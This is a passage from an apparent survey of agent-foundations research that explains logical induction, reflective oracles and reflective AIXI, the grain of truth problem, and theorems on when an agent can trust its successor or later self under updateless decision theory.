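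Readers have since argued that the interesting property is therefore meeting the criterion for every deductive process, and that the paper should have emphasized it more. The algorithm has this property because it takes the process as an input and uses only what the process has released so far. It learns about arithmetic from theorems of arithmetic and about sets from theorems of set theory. The sentences don't have to be mathematical. If the process released descriptions of the pixels in a webcam image, the algorithm would learn to predict the video.

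The criterion for a single process also excludes some prices that seem ideal. Suppose a market prices every refutable sentence at exactly 0 from the start. Each day, a trader could take a growing number of free shares in a false sentence that the process has not yet refuted. The trader would risk nothing, and each day some plausible world would make the new shares valuable, so its highest plausible net worth would grow without limit. By definition, the trader would exploit the market even though the market had made no mistakes. The criterion thus compares prices with what the process has released and not directly with the truth, which is another reason to see it as a test of how a market learns.

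### No choice of what to think about

A person who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can concentrate on it and ignore irrelevant mathematics, but the algorithm can't. It adds traders in a fixed order and receives theorems in whatever order the process releases them, and neither order depends on which question someone needs answered. It spends time on every sentence the firm trades, even if most have nothing to do with the question.

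The logical induction criterion concerns whether traders can profit from the prices, and it gives no extra weight to a sentence because a decision depends on it. An agent with an hour to make a decision needs to know which calculations are worth doing, and logical induction has no theory of how to choose them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could choose the calculations. It would use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be relevant to its question, and train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of its time. They describe the idea as purely speculative.

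## Reflective oracles: predicting agents as powerful as oneself

Logical induction deals with limited computing time. Reflective oracles belong to a model that removes this limit to study how an agent can predict others as powerful as itself. AIXI has unlimited computing time but still cannot consider an environment that contains a second AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since the real world may well contain several equally powerful systems.

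The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and Player 2 wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If Player 1 is going to choose heads, Player 2 foresees this and chooses tails. But Player 1 foresees that too and chooses tails instead. No pair of moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

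A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict ordinary programs but not an opponent that also uses the oracle.

Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players choose at random. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. But the theory needs an explicit list of players, separate from the rest of the world, even though real players are physical objects in that world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment.

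### What the oracle must answer

The programs in their model can flip coins and query an oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that outputs 0 or 1 and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It means "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may query the same oracle, even about itself. An oracle is reflective if it follows this rule for every query:

| Probability that M outputs 1 | The oracle's answer |
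|---|---|
| above p | always 1, for "yes" |
| below p | always 0, for "no" |
| exactly p | either, at random if need be |

Repeated queries determine M's probability to any desired accuracy. If the probability is 0.3, the oracle answers "no" for p = 0.5, "yes" for p = 0.25 and "no" for p = 0.375, which shows that it is between 0.25 and 0.375. No series of queries can confirm that it is exactly 0.3.

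The freedom in the last row of the table prevents a liar paradox. Let M be a program that queries (M, 1/2) and then outputs the opposite of the answer. We can try different ways for the oracle to respond:

| How often the oracle answers 1 | How often M outputs 1 | What the rule then requires |
|---|---|---|
| always | never | always answer 0 |
| 70% of the time | 30% of the time | always answer 0 |
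| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | any answer will do |
| never | always | always answer 1 |

Only the third row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. M can still contradict each answer, but the rule depends only on the probability of M's output, which is exactly one half.

### Why such an oracle exists

It is harder to show that one oracle can follow the rule for all programs at once, since each answer may depend on programs that depend on other answers. Like the 2013 probabilistic logic, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem:

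1. Start with a guess consisting of two lists. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. A partly completed run counts as a separate program.
2. Revise the answers. If the second list puts M's probability above p, the new answer to (M, p) is 1, and if it is below p, the new answer is 0. If it is exactly p, any probability of answering 1 is an acceptable revision.
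3. Revise the programs' probabilities by looking one step ahead. If M starts with a coin flip, its new probability is the average of those listed for the two possible continuations. If it starts with a query, the listed answer probabilities determine the weights in this average. If M has already stopped, its output determines the probability.
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some guess is an acceptable revision of itself. Its answers follow the rule, and its probabilities for programs that stop are the true ones.

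Without the freedom in step 2, the answer would jump from 0 to 1 as M's probability passed p, and the theorem would not apply.

The 2013 logic's sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" has a close counterpart for the oracle. A program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle must answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so the program outputs 1 in 30 per cent of runs. In the logic, the reasoner was 70 per cent confident that the sentence's probability was 0.3 or higher. The program's output really is random, so 0.3 describes it correctly, whereas the sentence in the logic was false.

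Both systems ignore limits on computation, but the logic covers more because it assigns probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic, while the oracle deals only with the outputs of programs.

### Best responses and matching pennies

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

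(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries (E, 1/2) and takes the action that matches the answer. If the oracle answers at random, the actions are equally good. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs. Because each agent makes only one query and then stops, E can simulate a world full of such agents without getting stuck in a loop.

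In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Let *a* be the probability that Player 1 chooses heads and *b* the probability that Player 2 does.

- For Player 1, heads has expected utility b and tails has 1 − b, so Player 1's program E outputs 1 with probability b.
- For Player 2, heads has expected utility 1 − a and tails has a, so Player 2's program E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

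If b were above one half, the oracle's answers would always make Player 1 choose heads, so a would be 1. Player 2 would then always choose tails, making b equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If b were below one half, Player 1 would always choose tails and Player 2 would always choose heads, which is also a contradiction. So b must be one half, and similar reasoning gives the same value for a, with the randomness in both players' choices coming from the oracle's answers.

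Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium if their oracle is reflective, so both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or right, and they pass safely if they make the same choice. There are three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random with equal probability, in which case they crash half the time. A different reflective oracle produces each equilibrium, even though the drivers' code and goals are the same in all three cases.

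The theory therefore shows that agents can have correct expectations about each other, but not how they would arrive at them. People settle on which side of the road to drive on through laws, habit or communication. In the model, the choice of oracle determines the convention, and the agents cannot influence that choice.

### AIXI among its equals

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable because some of the programs it combines run forever without producing an output, and no computable method can identify all of them.

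A stronger version of the oracle's rule covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever otherwise. The oracle may treat it as if it output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0 the rest of the time. Every program's output probabilities then sum to 1, and a predictor with access to the oracle can combine the predictions of all programs with that access, including itself. Reflective AIXI uses this predictor in place of AIXI's original one, so the environments it considers can include other reflective AIXIs.

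### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had been working on a similar problem since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player starts with beliefs about the others, updates them by the rules of probability and plays the best response to them. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a little by changing strategy.

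The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe the others' strategies come from that set. Small sets with this property were easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set contains every strategy that cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form. But if we add Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

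Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proposed the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of players with a wide range of initial beliefs about the set. What the players achieve depends on what they know and how they choose:

| What the players know | How they choose | Outcome |
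|---|---|---|
| the game and each other's strategies | best response | a Nash equilibrium from the start |
| the game, which repeats forever | best response to their beliefs | play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| neither the game nor the strategies | best response to their beliefs | may never approach an equilibrium |
| neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1 |

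Leike and colleagues used the game of matching pennies to illustrate the failure in the third row. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Player 2 always chooses heads and so wins only a third of the time. Player 2 could easily do better, but it starts out almost certain that if it ever chooses tails, it will never win again. Winning a third of the time is better than that, so Player 2 never tries tails and never discovers its mistake. Player 1 has a similar belief about breaking its own pattern.

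Thompson sampling avoids this by making players experiment. Each player repeatedly picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. The result holds for any computable game, even if the players don't know at first that they have opponents. But it compares each player only with the best it can still do from its current position, so it does not count permanent losses from earlier experiments.

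The 2016 paper presented the second row as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, judged that it had not fully proved this, and supplied a proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They constructed one strategy within the set that gives some weight to every other strategy in it, and each player can use this strategy as its initial belief about an opponent. They also showed that players need not know that their opponents reason in the same way, as the earlier paper had claimed.

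### How the result avoids earlier impossibility proofs

John Nachbar had proved that no set of strategies can meet a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that for every strategy that uses chance, the set must contain a deterministic strategy that always makes a move the first one might well have made. The oracle-based set does not meet this condition. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round t for the move program t is more likely to make, then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is one of these programs, say program n, so in round n it makes a move that this strategy never would.

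Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. If we add a small random amount to each payoff, players will almost never find two moves exactly equally good, so they will not randomise. But in matching pennies, players who don't randomise can't both predict each other and act rationally.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs in their setting can't include arbitrary real numbers, and that the way the oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that run forever can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This preserves the theorem, but it makes the players' indifference depend on how the oracle arbitrarily fills in those probabilities rather than on anything the players have learned about the game.

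The convergence results also require all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but more sensible for an agent predicting itself and perhaps for members of a common culture.

### How close a computer can get

If a finite group of programs query the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times, we can get suitable answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. The proof that suitable answers exist for all programs gives no method for finding them. Leike and colleagues later showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can make a series of guesses for each answer that converges to the right one.

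At stage k, their algorithm guesses the answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the guesses fit the rule so far. It then looks for more precise guesses that also cover the next query. If it finds none, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, and the existence proof guarantees that some series of guesses can continue forever, so every guess eventually becomes final. As with logical induction, nobody can say in general when a guess will become final.

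Even so, this is better than the known results for AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit-computable, although an approximately optimal version is. For this reason, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world. Reflective AIXI's algorithm can stop at any time and give a provisional answer.

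Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, because an oracle can assign any probabilities to the outputs of programs that never stop, including probabilities that no algorithm could approximate.

### Predictors that include themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, considered the arbitrary filling-in a drawback. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they studied agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. One version uses a reflective oracle. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a single predictor. This predictor combines all programs that can query the device a limited number of times, and gives more weight to simpler ones.

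| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of a query** | the output of any program | the next bit of a sequence, according to one predictor |
| **Programs that run forever** | the oracle fills in their probabilities arbitrarily | they add nothing to the prediction |
| **Agents' initial beliefs** | may differ | must be the same |
| **Planning** | over an infinite future | a limited number of steps ahead |

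Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether the rules for the new device determine a unique predictor. If the rules don't, something outside the agents must still select one of several consistent sets of expectations.

These agents also behave differently from those that play Nash equilibria. They can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. There, each agent's strategy is best given its beliefs, including any belief that its actions are correlated with those of others.

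### No limit on thinking

None of these devices describes an agent that must act before it has finished thinking. A program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and outputs 1 if it is a 7 will eventually stop, so a single query to a reflective oracle reveals whether the digit is a 7. An agent with the oracle never has to give that a probability of 10 per cent, as a logical inductor might. Running the algorithm for a limit-computable oracle doesn't provide a theory of how to act before a computation finishes, because the algorithm's early guesses may be wrong and it gives no measure of how far to trust them.

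An agent can also use the oracle to predict other agents. A parent can find out, as precisely as it likes, how likely its successor is to take each action in any situation. It can then base its trust in the successor on these predictions, a method the Vingean principle rules out.

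## Trusting a successor by probability

A logical inductor has limited computing time and no oracle, so it cannot look up what its later self will do. To trust that self, it needs more general grounds, as the Vingean principle requires. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Researchers have since tried to extend this trust from prices to decisions.

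### The self-trust theorem

An inductor's prices also give expected values. If "the program outputs 1" costs 30 cents and the only other possible output is 0, the expected output is 0.3. Pₙ(x) is the price of x on day n, Eₙ is an expected value on day n, and f(n) is a later day, such as day n + 1 or day 2ⁿ. The function f must not be too slow to compute.

The theorem concerns the cases where the later price of x turns out to be above some level p. A weight, w, picks out these cases. It is 0 if the price on day f(n) is at most p, 1 if the price is at least p + δ, and rises evenly in between, where δ is a small margin. Then

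Eₙ(x · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w).

Here x counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that tends to zero as n grows". As in the other theorems about logical inductors, x is the n-th sentence on an infinite list that a fast program can write out. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give x a probability above p, it now gives x a probability of at least p under that supposition.

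Suppose that on day n the inductor expects one of two later prices for x:

| Later price of x | Chance of this price | Chance of this price with x true |
|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 60% | 57% |
| 20 cents | 40% | 8% |

Let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.01. The weight is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, so Eₙ(w) is 0.6. The theorem requires at least a 54 per cent chance (0.9 × 60 per cent) that the price is high and x is true, and here the chance is 57 per cent. Today's price is the total of the last column, 65 cents, which is also the average of the two later prices. If the inductor gave a probability close to 1 to the later price being well above 90 cents, today's price would already have to be about 90 cents or more.

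Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from a result about averages. In the limit, Eₙ(x · w) equals today's expectation of the product of the later price and w. The later price is above p whenever w is above zero, so this expectation is at least p · Eₙ(w).

The theorem uses a gradual weight because of liar sentences. Let y be "on day f(n), the price of y is at most 90 cents". If the later price is above 90 cents, y is false. With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would require the inductor to give y a probability of 90 per cent exactly when y is false. The gradual weight avoids this because the inductor expects a later price so close to 90 cents that Eₙ(w) tends to zero, and the inequality holds.

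### Why Löb's theorem does not block it

A proof-based agent could trust a successor with the same theory only by ruling out every possible proof of a contradiction, however long. Under the self-trust theorem, the inductor only has to think it unlikely that it will give a contradiction a probability above 90% on day f(n), which is a prediction about one finite calculation.

Trust also has different consequences in the two settings. If PA proves □x → x, then by Löb's theorem it also proves x. An inductor can trust its later price for x and still give x any price today, because that trust only concerns what to think if the later price is high. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successor.

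An inductor can even come to trust a theory stronger than the one it learns from, which no agent on the ladder of theories could do. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that sees only PA's theorems comes to trust ZFC in the same limited way as PA, for proofs up to a given length. A program that assumed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction would do this too, but it would also trust inconsistent theories for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a fast program can list a series of inconsistent theories, an inductor comes to distrust the n-th theory by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction in that theory is extremely long.

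### From later beliefs to later decisions

In simple cases, an agent that trusts its later beliefs can also trust its later decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between a ticket that pays $1 if x is true and a guaranteed 50 cents. With the prices in the table above, the ticket is worth 65 cents today. If the agent leaves the choice to its later self, that self will take the ticket if it is priced at 95 cents and the guaranteed payment if the ticket is priced at 20. The expected payoff from waiting is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50, or 77 cents, which is more than the 65 cents the agent can expect from choosing the ticket today.

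This works because the two payoffs are fixed in advance and both selves want money. The self-trust theorem is about the accuracy of later prices, and a successor can have accurate beliefs but bad goals. The theorem also assumes that the same algorithm will be running on day f(n), so it doesn't cover an agent that rewrites itself. And many decisions affect the facts they depend on, so to choose well, the later self needs good estimates of what would follow from actions it may never take.

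Garrabrant and colleagues did not present logical induction as a way of making decisions. Someone has to add a rule for choosing actions and prove that the agent will not choose to replace that rule.

### An inductor against a simple rival

Sam Eisenstat proved what Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) calls a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction. The proof, written up in 2018, concerns an agent that chooses 0 or 1 every day forever and has a formula for the utility of each infinite sequence of choices. Each day it compares the expected utility of choosing 0 with that of choosing 1, in both cases carrying on as itself afterward, and takes the better option.

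The formula must be continuous, which means that a long enough list of early choices determines the utility to within any chosen margin. This excludes the goal in the procrastination paradox, because however long the button has gone unpressed, the utility could still turn out to be 0 or 1. Continuity also makes choices matter less and less as the days go on, so Eisenstat rescales the utilities to keep the difference between good and bad choices visible.

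The rival is a fast program, B, that gives an action for each day. The theorem fixes a number of steps, c, and states that in the limit the agent expects to gain nothing by letting B choose for c steps before taking over again. For two days, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. By its own rule, the agent prefers its choice today to B's, if it will choose for itself tomorrow in either case.
2. If B did choose today, the agent would still prefer its own choice to B's tomorrow.
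3. Today's expectations match what the agent expects its expectations to be tomorrow. So it already prefers "B today, then me" to "B on both days".
4. Therefore it prefers choosing on both days to letting B choose on both.

The same steps extend the result to three days, then four, up to c. The argument uses trust in later beliefs at step 3.

The proof also assumes that, in the limit, the agent assigns the same expected utility to "I will act as I usually do" as to the particular action it would take. A hostile environment could break this assumption by simulating the agent and punishing whatever it does. Each particular action would then seem to be worth one half, while acting as usual would be worth 0.

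The assumption has to hold even if something else chose the last few actions. With c steps there are 2ᶜ such histories. Each approximation eventually becomes accurate, but if c grew over time, new approximations would keep being added, perhaps faster than the old ones became accurate, so there might never be a time when all of them were accurate. The agent could then be sure that a plan would succeed if carried through, and still not start it for fear of abandoning it partway.

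The restriction on B is more serious. B's choices cannot depend on the inductor's prices, and if B observed its surroundings, the agent would usually take too long to work out what B would do. The theorem therefore compares the agent only with procedures whose actions the agent can calculate in advance. The Vingean principle was meant for successors as capable as the agent, whose actions the agent cannot calculate in advance.

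The agent's memory also limits the result. If the agent keeps an exact record of only its last ten or so actions, the proof covers only about that many steps. A later self that has forgotten B's takeover will assume it had been acting normally, so its opinion is no longer about the question today's self is asking.

Finally, an inductor learns to judge the actions it usually takes, but gets little evidence about the others. Eisenstat's agent can use the formula to work out what another choice would have led to. A real agent has no such formula, and it will rarely, if ever, have tried rewriting its own code.

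### Agents that choose as if in advance

Some agents want to change their decision rule even if they trust their later beliefs completely. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse, because paying would only lose it $10. Such an agent would rewrite itself before the toss if it could, so its decision rule does not tile.

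Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows UDT gives the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues set out to prove that UDT tiles. They define trusting another agent as not wanting to modify it when given the chance. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI that is content to let people modify it.

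The theory has two versions. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it is 80 per cent confident that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

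UDT 1.1 has an easy tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, instead of changing its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to and then act as if it had. Both policies have the same utility, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the one with self-modification.

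Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, which leaves it no later decision to trust. UDT 1.0 is a better model of a successor because each response is a new decision. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent will also judge each of that policy's actions at least as good. The proof works, but it nearly assumes that the agent already trusts its own decisions.

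### A theorem that respects the Vingean principle

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five others. Imagine a delivery robot that can use the morning to lock in its route for the afternoon, left or right. The assumptions are:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification fixes one response to one other observation, and the response it fixes is not a further self-modification.
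- **Fine-grained fairness.** Locking in "left" is worth the same as pretending to lock it in and then going left anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The robot expects at least as much from "whichever route belongs to the best overall plan" as from the best plan written out in full.
- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the route it will judge best in the afternoon is also the one in the best overall plan.
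- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know which route it will choose.

The proof compares locking in "left" with the best morning action that leaves the robot unmodified:

1. By fairness, locking in "left" is worth the same as pretending to do so and then going left.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an afternoon route.
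3. By faith in joint argmax, that combination is worth no more than some ordinary morning action followed by "whichever route belongs to the best plan".
4. By action coordination, "whichever route belongs to the best plan" can be replaced with "whichever route I judge best this afternoon".
5. The robot already knows that it will take the route it judges best, so adding this changes nothing. What remains is the value of an ordinary morning action.

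So the robot never strictly prefers to lock in a route. It reaches this conclusion without predicting which route it will take, as the Vingean principle requires.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, faith in joint argmax. Suppose the robot believes that going left is worth 7 and going right is worth 5, but it has not finished the calculation that compares them and thinks each equally likely to come out on top. It then values "whichever comes out on top" at 6, so it locks in "left" instead. Faith in joint argmax excludes this case by requiring the robot to value its future choice as highly as if it had already found it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

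*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft, tries to weaken this assumption. If the robot undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. This follows easily from the proof above, since only step 3 uses the assumption. In the example, both amounts are 1. The draft then argues that a learning agent's average error tends to zero over time. This requires a much longer argument and further assumptions, including that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent. Even if the average tends to zero, large errors can still occur, provided they become rare enough.

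Demski and colleagues call their theorems sketches and point out other gaps. The agent must form expectations about its own expectations, and the 2013 probabilistic logic that could support this is uncomputable. Demski and colleagues also think it should be possible to relax the severe limits on self-modification, but not completely, because an agent that changes itself permanently never sees the full consequences within a finite time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies systems that must verify a change to themselves before making it, also concludes that some restriction is necessary. It argues that self-reference creates a failure that a better measure of success cannot remove, although limits on evaluation and on the number of proposed changes can.

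### UDT for an agent that is still thinking

The obvious next step is to combine UDT with logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's beliefs from before it observed anything. A logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so commitments based on them could be terrible.

A variation on counterfactual mugging suggests a way to limit the damage. The coin is now biased to an unknown degree, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the coin then lands tails, the predictor has to work out whether the agent would have paid after heads. There are two ways it could do so:

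- It considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses. UDT then uses the tosses to estimate the bias, and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- It considers what the agent would do after every series of practice tosses that might have occurred. UDT then ignores the tosses it saw, treats the coin as fair, and pays.

So UDT already learns from evidence when its response to that evidence affects only the situation it is in. Demski and colleagues want an inductor to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that later, better prices can override early ones. They do not yet know which conditions would ensure this.

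They also need to decide what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, and they choose the agent's whole list of prices. But on any given day an inductor sets meaningful prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating the next day's whole price list is longer than any of these, so the inductor has no meaningful price for it.

Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction as a remedy, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. The method sets the prices of these very long sentences separately, which it can do without breaking the logical induction criterion. Today's price for x must equal the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the probability of each list. In the earlier example, lists with x at 95 cents have a total probability of 60 per cent and lists with x at 20 cents have 40 per cent, so today's price is 65 cents.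 When tomorrow's list arrives, the agent updates on it by the ordinary rules of probability, as it would on the result of an experiment.

These conditions are too weak by themselves. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, in which case it would assign probability zero to every change of mind it later had. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction needs further conditions, and they only conjecture that some set of these would lead to a tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not a good one and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

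### Messages between decisions, and trust between inductors

Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust* (2025), makes self-modification less artificial. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class that always succeeded and had known effects. In the sequel, any action may disrupt the agent's later computation, and the agent assigns a probability to this. For example, a robot climbing a ladder might fall and damage its processor. Demski considers the result an incremental improvement.

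According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the work began when Scott Garrabrant suggested letting the separate decisions of a UDT agent communicate. Communication addresses the weak point of UDT 1.0. In the two-button game, a note reading "I pressed green" would be enough to make green the better second choice. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he started over several times.

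Demski has since set aside the search for a perfect decision theory to model something closer to what happens in leading AI labs, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a research mentoring programme. He now studies two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

The self-trust theorem does not answer this, because it covers only an inductor's own later prices. Two inductors that receive the same theorems will eventually agree on everything those theorems settle, but they can disagree forever about the rest. Moral questions may be among those left unsettled. One motive for the project is to understand how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions that they are uncertain about themselves.

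Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes the method. He and Anson Berns translate results from *Deference Done Better* (2021), by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues, into logical induction. Dorst and colleagues asked when someone should prefer to let an expert make any decision for them. Their condition is that, for any quantity and any level t, the person's expected value for the quantity must be at least t, supposing that the expert's estimate is at least t. This condition has nearly the same form as the self-trust theorem, with an expert's estimate in place of one's own later price. It also extends the $1 ticket example to every choice between options with fixed payoffs.

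The translated condition is a test of trustworthiness. Berns has mostly looked for proposals that fail it and Demski for proposals that pass. Demski released a folder of AI chats, summaries and recorded meetings rather than stating individual theorems in the post, and he was still writing out the results in his own words. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had checked the proofs in Lean, but Demski had not read the Lean versions, even the statements of the theorems. Several times he had found large gaps between the explanation of a result and what Claude had verified in Lean. Until someone checks the explanations against the Lean versions, it is unclear which claims about trust the project has established.

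Demski also lists limits that would remain even if every proof were right. The model leaves out updatelessness and predictions that affect their own truth, so it doesn't cover cases like counterfactual mugging. It addresses which goal to give an AI, not whether training would produce a system that pursues it.

### Old and new guarantees

The proof-based methods and the probabilistic theorems differ in what an agent can trust and for how long:

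| Result | What the agent trusts | For how long | How certainly | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of theories | a successor's proofs in a weaker theory | one generation per step down | proof | every theory on the ladder is sound |
| Parametric polymorphism | a successor's proofs in the same theory | any number of generations, each with safety for κ steps, a number the agent does not know | proof | the goal divides into finite stretches of time |
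| Self-trust theorem | its own later prices | up to a chosen later day | probability, with an error that vanishes in the limit | the same algorithm keeps running |
| Eisenstat's theorem | its own choices over those of a simple rival | a fixed number of steps | expected utility, in the limit | a known utility formula, full memory, good estimates after a few outside choices |
| Main theorem for UDT 1.0 | its later choices by the same rule | any later decision, with one response open to change at a time | expected utility, with no error term | faith in joint argmax and the four other assumptions |

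The newer results let an agent trust a later self that has the same methods and more time to think, without each successor having to use a weaker theory than the last. They also allow ordinary goals, whereas proof-based agents could mostly guarantee each other only that nothing bad would happen within some period. But confidence can fall over a long series of successors. If each handover has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that a hundred in a row all go well is only about 37 per cent. Proofs in a sound theory do not have this problem, because their conclusions are true.

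Trust is also a weaker condition in the newer decision theorems. The original proof-based agent approved a successor only after proving that the goal would be achieved. Eisenstat's agent and the UDT agent conclude only that they expect no improvement from the alternatives they can consider. Such an agent could correctly leave its later self unmodified while expecting that self to fail most of the time, as long as every available modification looked at least as bad.

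## Cooperating by probability

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. An uncertain agent could instead cooperate if it assigns a probability above a fixed threshold *p*, such as 0.9, to its opponent cooperating. Logicians call such a belief a *p-belief*.

When two such programs meet and predict each other correctly, they may both be certain of cooperation and cooperate, or both be certain of defection and defect. Barasz and colleagues noted that both outcomes also look consistent for the original FairBots, but Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection for them. The theorem does not hold for beliefs, so two FairBots that rely on beliefs may cooperate or defect.

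*Comparing Payor & Löb* connects this loss to self-trust. An agent that uses probabilities can think its opinion about x is very probably accurate and still consider x unlikely. This lets a logical inductor trust its later prices, but it also means the argument that two FairBots will cooperate no longer works.

### Why an agent with an oracle defects

Agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best response defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 for any q, or by 1/3 if we divide the payoffs by 3 to keep utilities between 0 and 1.

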